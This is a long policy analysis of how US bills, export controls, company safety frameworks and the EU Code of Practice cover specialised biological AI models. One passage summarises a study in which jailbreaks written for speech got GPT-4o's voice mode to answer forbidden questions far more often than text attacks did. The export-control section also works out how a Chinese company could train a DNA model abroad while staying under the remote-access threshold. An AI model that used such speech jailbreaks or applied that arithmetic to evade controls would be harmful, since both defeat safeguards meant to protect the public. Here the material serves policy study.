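The spending test would catch well-funded AI companies that have not yet earned much. It would probably leave most biology laboratories in the lowest tier, even if they trained a frontier model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, developers in that tier would publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual compliance audit. Only very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent organisation to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

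The wording on weapons suits biological models better than California's does. A newly designed sequence may not look much like expert advice, but it could count as assistance that isn't publicly available. But the better wording would matter little in practice unless the model first qualified as a foundation model.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill requires this official to consider improvements in algorithms, which is strange because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and that is usually a reason to lower a threshold. A higher threshold could make sense if models just above 10^26 came to seem harmless. The rulemaking power covers compute, revenue and spending but not the definition of a foundation model, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover specialised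 models.

(Anyone checking this in the July text should know that its definitions have numbers but its cross-references use letters. "Subsection (l)" means the twelfth definition, which is "frontier model".)

The definition also limits the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power wouldn't cover a biological model that posed the same risk but wasn't a frontier model.

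### Federal proposals in December 2026

None of the federal proposals has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

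The revision removed a provision in the July version that would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the bill covered. The July version's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one of these bills in its present form, a developer could have to meet both federal and state requirements.

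The two rivals are the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who would test the models and what would happen before release:

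| Proposal | Stage | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed in the House | Independent organisations assess models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside AI companies test models against federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate | Developers need approval to release a model, and independent organisations assess it |

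Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would probably have the most effect on which tests a model gets, because the government would run tests before a company used the model, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes its subject as "frontier artificial intelligence", which leaves unclear whether the Act would cover a large DNA model. The developer of a specialised model should check how each bill defines "frontier model" before reading about licences or evaluators.

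In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that the draft would override state AI laws, unlike the three newer proposals. The negotiators had not published the bill's text. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has since released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

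The bill under negotiation would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", in Stan's words. If that phrase survived, a specialised model might be more likely to qualify than under a definition that requires general output, since a protein model could be the most advanced in the world at designing proteins. But Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, so the negotiators seem to have general-purpose models in mind. Cruz has also said that the talks concern catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, so, as in California, a law meant to prevent biological harm could fail to cover biological models.

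Two narrower proposals also depend on labels. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March, uses "foundation model" in its title instead of "frontier model". A bill with that label could cover smaller models if it set no high compute threshold, but a DNA model would still have to meet the bill's definition of "foundation model".

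*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the chance of action before the midterm elections had essentially gone. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will expire. Supporters would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, possibly with different definitions.

A company that trains very large models may face federal oversight before Congress passes any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Meanwhile, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in place.

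## Checking which export controls reach a model

Export controls are laws that require a licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technical information to another country. Governments write them as lists of items, so an exporter first has to identify what it is exporting. An AI company might export advanced chips, remote use of those chips, a model's weights (its trained parameters), other software, technical data or laboratory equipment. Different rules cover these exports, and one product can involve several of these categories.

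In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Each entry on its list has a code. The first digit gives the category (4 is computers), and the letter shows whether the entry covers equipment (A), software (D) or technology (E), meaning technical information. An item that isn't on the list usually needs no licence unless its destination, recipient or intended use is a problem. The bureau's regulations don't cover published software or information.

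### The US control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the US export control list in the last week of the Biden administration. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was one of the United States' 18 closest partners in the scheme, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. An exception let companies based in those partner countries receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

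The entry didn't require a model to be general-purpose. A DNA model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations probably wouldn't count as a frontier model under California law, but it would have needed an export licence if its developer had kept the weights private. No known biological model had been trained with close to that many operations.

The entry also had no lower threshold for biological data, unlike President Biden's 2023 executive order. But the bureau's explanation of the rule does describe a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice. That description fits a model that can explain things in words, which ESM3 and Evo 2 can't do.

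The bureau's argument for a threshold of 10^26 operations also works less well for biology. The bureau reasoned that controlling smaller models would be ineffective because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. This was a good argument about chatbots, but a biological model trained with 10^24 operations could be among the best of its kind. Still, a threshold of 10^23 for biological models would have made little difference at first. It would have covered the largest version of ESM3, whose weights EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers, but not Evo 2, because Arc Institute published the weights.

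#### Open weights and models built on them

A note to the entry excluded published weights, regardless of their training compute. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that this follows from the general exclusion of published software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave policy reasons, saying that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the benefits of open models, for example to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being.

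The exclusion extended to models that someone had built from published weights, unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25% of the total, whichever was higher. (The explanatory part of the same document gives 2 × 10^25. The figure in the entry itself is the one to use, and it is exactly a quarter of 10^26, so the other is probably a mistake.)

The biotechnology company in the earlier example adds 10^24 operations of DNA training to a text model trained with 2 × 10^26. If the text model's weights were public, the company could have sent its new weights anywhere without a licence under this entry, but it would have needed one if it had instead bought a private copy of an equally good text model.

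A second note excluded some private models. It set a threshold equal to the number of operations needed, using the best published methods, to match the most advanced open model on widely used benchmarks. A developer didn't need a licence under 4E091 for a private model trained with fewer operations than that. The threshold could therefore rise over time. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, any private model trained with fewer would be free of the control.

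This makes sense for chatbots, since nobody needs to steal a private model that is worse than a free one, but much less sense for specialised models. The control converted benchmark results into a number of operations and applied that number to "any artificial intelligence model". A better open chatbot could therefore have exempted a private DNA model, even if the chatbot was useless for designing DNA.

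#### Counting synthetic data

The rule used the same basic formula for training compute as the European Commission, but was stricter about synthetic data. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the compute used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to count the compute used to train that model.

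A small protein model could have crossed the threshold this way. Its developer might have used only 10^24 operations, a fifth of them to train on unpublished examples from a private chatbot that was trained with 2 × 10^26. The protein model's total under 4E091 would have included the chatbot's training and come to slightly over 2 × 10^26. In the EU, the developer could leave out the chatbot's training.

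#### The withdrawal

Companies never had to comply with the control. The rule set a compliance date of 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The bureau also told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

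The entry stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after that announcement, which many people treat as the date of the repeal. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to decide whether the press release was itself a "rule". The bureau formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so older copies of the list still contain it.

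### Software and laboratory equipment

An export control can also describe what software does and ignore how much compute anyone used. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence, for every country except Canada, to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. The entry, 0D521, covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a common type of image-recognition model) for this job. The software has to do all of the following:

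- let a user mark objects of interest, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface
- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the marked examples
- train the network to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in other images

Someone could run such a program on a single workstation and still need a licence to export it. A very large multimodal model might find the same vehicles but fall outside the entry, because its developer didn't specially design it for satellite images and it may lack one of the four functions. A control based on function can therefore cover small specialised tools that fall below a compute threshold, while leaving out general models that do the same work.

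The bureau created this entry in a part of the list meant for temporary controls and renewed it more than once. An exporter should check the current list before relying on the entry.

Export controls can also cover the machines that produce training data. The day after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, the bureau published controls on advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and on certain mass spectrometers used to study proteins. Entry 3A069 covers the equipment, and 3E069 covers related technology. The bureau justified the controls partly on the grounds that these instruments can produce large amounts of high-quality biological data suitable for developing AI and biological design tools.

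These entries cover the instrument whether or not the buyer trains a model. They might slow down someone who needs new measurements of cells or proteins, but they would do little to stop anyone from training a model like Evo 2, because Arc Institute shares Evo 2's training data as well as its code and weights.

### Remote access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, companies have also needed a licence since November 2023 to export these chips to a business outside China whose ultimate parent company is in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this requirement in guidance in May 2026. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned in a third country.

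The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November 2026 rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The press release refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but regardless of that label, the rule covers chips and computers already on the control list because of their performance.

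An exporter needs a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The owner of a data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

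"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, either in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. This measure multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

That is about 2,400 A100 chips. If the chips averaged 50% of their maximum speed, training a model with as much compute as Evo 2 40B would take

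2.25 × 10^24 ÷ (0.5 × 7.5 × 10^17) = 6 million seconds, or about 69 days

So a Chinese company could train a DNA model of that size abroad in about ten weeks without the data centre passing the threshold, if the data centre had no other customers from these countries. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than eight years. The rule may be a serious obstacle to training a leading chatbot, but it is unlikely to stop anyone from training a leading biological model.

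The kind of AI matters somewhat, because Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, which normally means systems that choose which products or videos to show people. Otherwise, a company gains nothing by calling its product a language model or a biological model. Data centres that already provide significant computing to these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The bureau accepts comments on the rule until 19 January.

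The same rule added licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt, though the exporter must report the shipments.

### EU and Australia Group lists

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers some biotechnology, but Qureshi and colleagues report that it doesn't list the weights or software of biological AI models.

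Part of the reason is that the EU's biological entries largely follow the lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of more than forty governments that coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The group's biological lists include dangerous pathogens and toxins, certain genetic material, and equipment such as fermenters, but they appear to have no entry for AI models.

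One export control entry covers software for machines that make DNA, if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. Evo 2 can propose new sequences, but the entry concerns software designed for those machines, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only outputs a sequence as text. A company that built a DNA model into a machine's own software should check the entry more carefully.

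An unlisted item can still need authorisation in the EU if the exporter knows that someone intends to use it for biological weapons, or if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be for such a use. This provision could in principle apply to the private weights of a protein model, but it depends on someone knowing about the customer's plans.

Qureshi and colleagues propose adding biological foundation models to the EU's export control list. They think this would help prevent dangerous models from spreading across borders, which the AI Act isn't designed to do, though it wouldn't help against people who misuse a model inside the EU.

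A more serious problem is that the proposal would miss open models, which malicious users could get most easily. The EU's list generally excludes software and technology in the public domain, much as US law excludes published material, so simply adding biological models to the list would cover private weights, such as those of the largest ESM3, but not the open version. To cover open models, legislators would have to change the exclusion as well, which would restrict scientific publication. They would also have to define "biological foundation model", and the US entries suggest two quite different ways to do it, by compute or by function.

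### Evo 2, downloaded and served through an interface

Suppose a Malaysian laboratory wants to use Evo 2 40B. It could download the model from a US website and run it on its own chips, or send requests to a copy that a US company runs.

| Item | Laboratory downloads the model | Laboratory uses an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Published, so no US licence | Stay with the company |
| Software | Published, so no US licence | Mostly stays with the company |
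| Technical data | Published, so no US licence | Depends on the output |
| Chips | Licence needed to import advanced US chips | None sent to the laboratory |
| Remote computing | None, on its own chips | Depends on the customers and the amount |
| Laboratory equipment | None | None |

The download is the simpler case because Arc Institute has published the weights, code and training data, so the US regulations don't apply to them. They would also have been exempt under 4E091, both because they were public and because the model was too small. An upload from Germany would probably be exempt too, under the EU's public-domain exclusion. However, the chip supplier may now need a licence to send the chips to Malaysia. In this example, US law controls the hardware more tightly than the model, even though the laboratory could use the same chips for something harmless.

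If the laboratory uses the model through an interface, the weights never leave the company's servers, so the company doesn't export them. Even the AI Diffusion Rule added no restrictions on such access. The model's output does cross the border. A generated DNA sequence is usually not a listed item, but the company would have to consider the controls on technical data if its service produced information specific to making a controlled pathogen.

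The remote-access rule probably wouldn't matter for a small Malaysian laboratory. It could matter if the laboratory had a Chinese parent company and the data centre provided a lot of computing to such customers, though ordinary use of a DNA model would account for only a small part of the threshold. Answering requests to a model may not count as providing computing "to or for" a customer in the way that renting out chips does, so a large provider should get advice.

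Product names can also mislead. NVIDIA offers Evo 2 as a "microservice" that generates biological sequences, but customers can often run NVIDIA's microservices on their own machines. An exporter needs to find out whether the customer gets a copy of the weights or only sends requests to someone else's copy.

If a US company fine-tunes Evo 2 on confidential data and sends the new weights to the laboratory privately, US export regulations apply because those weights aren't published. Now that 4E091 is gone, the company would probably still not need a licence for Malaysia, but it would have to check the recipient and the intended use. US law also restricts any support that Americans knowingly give to a biological weapons programme, including support that involves a model anyone can download.

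## Which models company safety frameworks cover and what they test

AI companies also test some models that no law requires them to test, under their own policies, called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer does if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one, and none of them sets its own compute threshold to decide which models to cover.

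### How the companies define coverage

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the definition closest to a legal one. A frontier model must have learned from a large data set, "display significant generality", be able to perform a "wide range of distinctive tasks" and have "high-impact capabilities". "Significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities" match the EU's AI Act, and "distinctive tasks" matches California's SB 53. The model's general abilities to reason and act must also be close to or exceed those of other Google models. On its website, Google DeepMind simply calls its "most powerful foundation models" frontier models.

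OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. A deployment is a release under particular conditions, so OpenAI may have to reassess an old model if it publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune it. The framework's examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and major new agents even if only OpenAI's staff use them.

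OpenAI is rewriting this framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI made the decision after a model called Astra neared the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version yet, so the 2025 text is still the one to check.

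OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models in the EU's systemic risk tier. Its coverage therefore depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, while the Preparedness Framework's doesn't. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally fall outside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the Preparedness Framework could still cover it. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework for California's law.

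Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the broadest clause. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers "all publicly deployed models". The report also covers a model used only inside the company if its risks from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) or from automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report.

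| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What mainly decides coverage | Public deployment | Plausible dangerous capability | Being a frontier model |
| Compute threshold | None | None | None |
| Must the model be general? | No | No | Yes |
| Models used only internally | Some, because of misalignment or automated research | Major new agents, and some models still in development | High-risk uses of models that reach certain thresholds |

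The companies apply these definitions themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, decides unclear cases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, similarly finds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's new reports still largely depend on self-reporting, though it thinks they improve transparency.

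### Applying the clauses to a protein model

Suppose each company built the world's best model for designing proteins, and the model could not converse.

Google DeepMind's framework would probably leave out a protein model, because it lacks general reasoning ability and may not count as a general model. The company says it "may" screen non-frontier models to see whether they need a full assessment. This screening draws on a model's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. A protein model can't take most of these benchmarks, so its scores would reveal little about what it could do in biology.

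OpenAI's framework could cover the model under its "Critical" threshold for biology, even though the model is unlikely to reach the lower "High" threshold. The "High" threshold concerns help for people with only basic technical training, and the model can't explain anything. The "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and a design tool might contribute to that without ever helping a novice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether there was a plausible chance of this.

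Anthropic's policy would cover the model once the company released it publicly. But it probably wouldn't count as "significantly more capable" than Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, so Anthropic might not analyse it until the next Risk Report, up to about six months later. The model might also fall below Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons. The higher threshold covers AI systems that could replace scarce experts throughout the development of a new weapon, and a protein model would help with only part of that work.

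If Anthropic kept the protein model for its own scientists, the policy probably wouldn't require a Risk Report to include it, because the clause on internal models mentions misalignment and automated research but not biological misuse. This case may arise, since *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, an AI company that works on drug discovery.

### Flagship and specialised models from the same company

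Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is a full assessment of Google's flagship model. It has about twelve pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, seven on cyberattacks and fifteen on harmful manipulation. Google assessed the model in all three areas, and so did independent testers. Other chapters cover the model's safeguards and the risk of losing control of it.

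When Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, a model of proteins and other molecules, in May 2024, they said they had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about its capabilities and risks. Consulting experts is different from testing a model against a threshold set in advance. Google DeepMind couldn't have used the thresholds in its safety framework, because it published the framework's first version nine days after the announcement.

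AlphaGenome, which predicts how DNA changes affect gene activity, came out in June 2025, when the framework was already in its second version. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a framework report on either AlphaFold 3 or AlphaGenome. The current definition would not require one, because neither model has Gemini's general reasoning abilities. The company may still have reviewed them under its wider responsibility policies, which also apply to models outside the framework.

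Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Veo (video), Lyria (music), Genie (interactive worlds) and Gemini Robotics as "Specialized models", but this product list doesn't determine what the company's safety framework covers. Veo and Lyria probably don't meet the framework's definition of a frontier model, however good their output is. Gemini Robotics is more likely to meet it, because Google describes it as able to reason and use tools.

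OpenAI's life-science model is much closer to its flagship. Teran describes GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, as OpenAI's first domain-specific frontier model, built for biology, drug discovery and medicine. It outperformed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI general-purpose model, on six of the eleven tasks in a biology benchmark. It comes with an extension that connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to approved organisations, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

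OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should cover GPT-Rosalind, because the framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. A specialised model can therefore be in scope if it is also a capable language model. OpenAI may not have written a new report on the model's safeguards, since the framework lets the company reuse an earlier report that addresses the same risks.

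A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general model. Teran reports that OpenAI tested it for biological risks and found that it could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but couldn't match expert help in developing new catastrophic weapons. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview in an equivalent tier the same month. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them.

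| Model | Date | Published assessment or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Full framework report, by Google and independent testers |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Consultation with more than 50 experts, by its developers |
| AlphaGenome | June 2025 | No framework report apparent |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Biological evaluations by OpenAI, with comments from SecureBio |
| GPT-Rosalind | April 2026 | Within the framework's scope, with access limited to approved organisations |

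### Tests with images, voices and actions

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers usually organise the dangerous-capability tests in these documents by type of harm, even for models that handle several kinds of data. The Gemini 4 Argon report, for example, has separate chapters for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but doesn't divide them into text, images and sound, so a reader has to look at each test to see what kind of input it used.

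Most tests of biological knowledge are in text. One exception is the *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), whose 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories test visual as well as written knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used versions of this test. A version without the images could miss a model's ability to diagnose a problem from a photograph.

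OpenAI has also tested voice separately. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, the company measured how far the model could shift people's political opinions. It rated the model's voice as low risk, but the model's written arguments slightly exceeded the threshold for medium risk. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips were 78% as effective as clips made by humans, and its spoken conversations were 65% as effective as human ones. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive voice models are now.

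In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it judged that the likely harms were not "severe", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for manipulation, and Google DeepMind's applies only to frontier models. A video generator that made very convincing fake speeches could therefore fall outside all three companies' main capability thresholds, although deception is one of the most obvious ways to misuse it.

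Tests of a model's actions usually involve software. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for example, check whether a model can use relevant tools as well as provide information. Tests like these could apply to a robot model that can also use a computer, but they don't measure whether it can move safely. An injury to one person would fall far below the level of harm these frameworks address, so the robot's developer would need ordinary product safety tests for that risk.

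### Whether safety training in text carries over to speech

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in writing may not refuse the same requests in another form. OpenAI checked this for GPT-4o by converting its written safety tests into speech and comparing the model's answers. For ordinary requests, the model's safety training carried over to speech almost completely. It avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and it answered harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio.

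But the spoken test used computer-generated voices, which may not represent the range of accents, background noise and emotion in real conversations. It also reused requests from existing written tests, whereas an attacker could write new ones specifically for speech.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined that possibility in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* by putting forbidden questions from six categories to the model's voice mode. The model resisted well when they read out the questions or attacks already known from text. With attacks designed for speech, the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 77.8%. Newer models may do better, but a company that only converted its written tests into audio could easily have missed this weakness.

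The two results are compatible, because safety training can carry over to speech for most users and still fail against someone looking for a way around it. Misuse tests are mainly about such people, so the second result matters more for dangerous capabilities. Neither result shows whether the same thing happens with video or robot actions.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models in the systemic risk tier, so signing it doesn't commit Google to assess AlphaFold 3 this way. For models in that tier, a signatory has to:

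1. identify systemic risks, both by following a set process and by considering the risks named in the Code
2. analyse those risks, including by testing the model
3. decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead with development, release or use
4. apply safety measures throughout the model's life and protect it from theft
5. assign responsibility for each risk within the company and document its decisions

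The Code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies may identify other risks, but they can't leave out manipulation just because their own framework does. This is one reason OpenAI's legal document covers more kinds of risk than its Preparedness Framework tracks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's process for finding risks with the frameworks of several companies.

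The Code also requires tests in the modalities relevant to the risk, so a signatory that released a voice model in the systemic risk tier would have trouble justifying a manipulation assessment based only on text. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators except in some cases, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

The decision to proceed still depends heavily on the company. Signatories must base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025), but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the EU's AI Office. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Code specifies the stages at which companies must disclose information but lets them decide what information is relevant.

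### Why biological evaluations are hard to compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Two companies can report that a model gives a novice little help and mean different things, because one might compare the model with an internet search and the other with an older chatbot.

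How a company scores refusals can make a large difference to a model's test results. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have answered. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25 would score 85% if refusals count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 80% if the company leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is cautious because it is more likely to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss it. But its score couldn't be compared directly with that of a company that treats refusals differently.

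GovAI also finds that companies concentrate on public releases and give less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which approved users get a model with fewer restrictions or special abilities. The approved users of GPT-Rosalind, for example, are more likely to have laboratories and expertise than the novices who take part in many biological tests, so a test designed for a public chatbot may not measure the relevant risk. Access checks make misuse less likely but don't reduce what the model can do.

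The GovAI report makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps its users and a specific response for each capability threshold. It also recommends that companies test their safeguards against biological misuse and report the results. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. They would improve the assessment of Gemini or GPT-6 Astra but wouldn't bring AlphaGenome into the systemic risk tier.

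A common format wouldn't solve every problem. Anthropic points out that different risks need different methods and that companies are still developing good practice for the risks in the Code. Teran reports a more basic concern among several experts that the field has produced many evaluations without first agreeing how much risk is tolerable. Without that agreement, two companies could get the same score on the same test and still disagree about whether to release a model.

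### Why developers concentrate on general assistants

The developers' main reason is that general abilities can contribute to many kinds of severe harm. Google DeepMind chose its current risk areas because its early research suggested severe harm was most likely there, and it says that assessing them requires testing agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. In describing biological risk, OpenAI emphasises wider access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work, which an assistant can provide but a protein model can't.

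Assistants also reach far more people, and one set of tests can cover many possible uses. A company with limited time and few biosecurity specialists has good reason to test assistants first. Teran's survey gives some further support for this priority because it reports recent evaluations in which biological foundation models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, including predictions about how mutations affect viruses.

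But Teran also reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. A framework built around general ability may therefore leave the most capable model for a particular dangerous task untested. OpenAI's Critical threshold already covers the danger of a model helping experts, so a focus on help for novices doesn't fully justify leaving out specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues also left narrow models out of "frontier AI" without assuming that they were safe.

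Teran notes that Isomorphic Labs doesn't give outsiders access to its latest drug-design models. Keeping the models private may prevent some misuse, but it also stops independent researchers from testing them. A framework built around external releases of general models also gives the company little reason to publish its own results.

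## Assessing the risk of a biological model

A protein or DNA model can fall outside both the frontier AI laws and the company frameworks whether or not it is dangerous. To judge the danger, an assessor has to determine what the model lets a trained biologist predict or design. Most existing tests of AI and biology instead measure whether a chatbot helps a novice.

### Why chatbot tests don't transfer

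Many chatbot tests are exams. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on expert-level biology and found that they beat every human expert's score. Other tests count refusals. SecureBio put dangerous questions to 52 AI models for *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The least cautious model refused under 10% of them, and the most cautious refused almost all.

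ESM3 and Evo 2 can't be tested with exam questions, because they don't take questions as input, and they can't refuse requests. Chan and colleagues point out that such models can't recognize what a user intends. Refusals aren't a good guide to risk even when a chatbot writes protein sequences, since they poorly predicted how risky the resulting sequences were in a benchmark that Chan and colleagues cite.

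Red-teaming transfers badly to biological models for a different reason. Testers usually check whether a chatbot will pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that testers of a biological model might have to check whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet. Confirming a positive result could mean making the model's design in a laboratory, so a thorough test could be more dangerous than the model itself.

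Biological models also vary widely. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, gives the example of a test for whether a protein design tool can design new toxins, which would be useless for a tool that assembles genomes. Each tool also takes specialist skill to run, so a poor result may only show that the tester used the tool badly.

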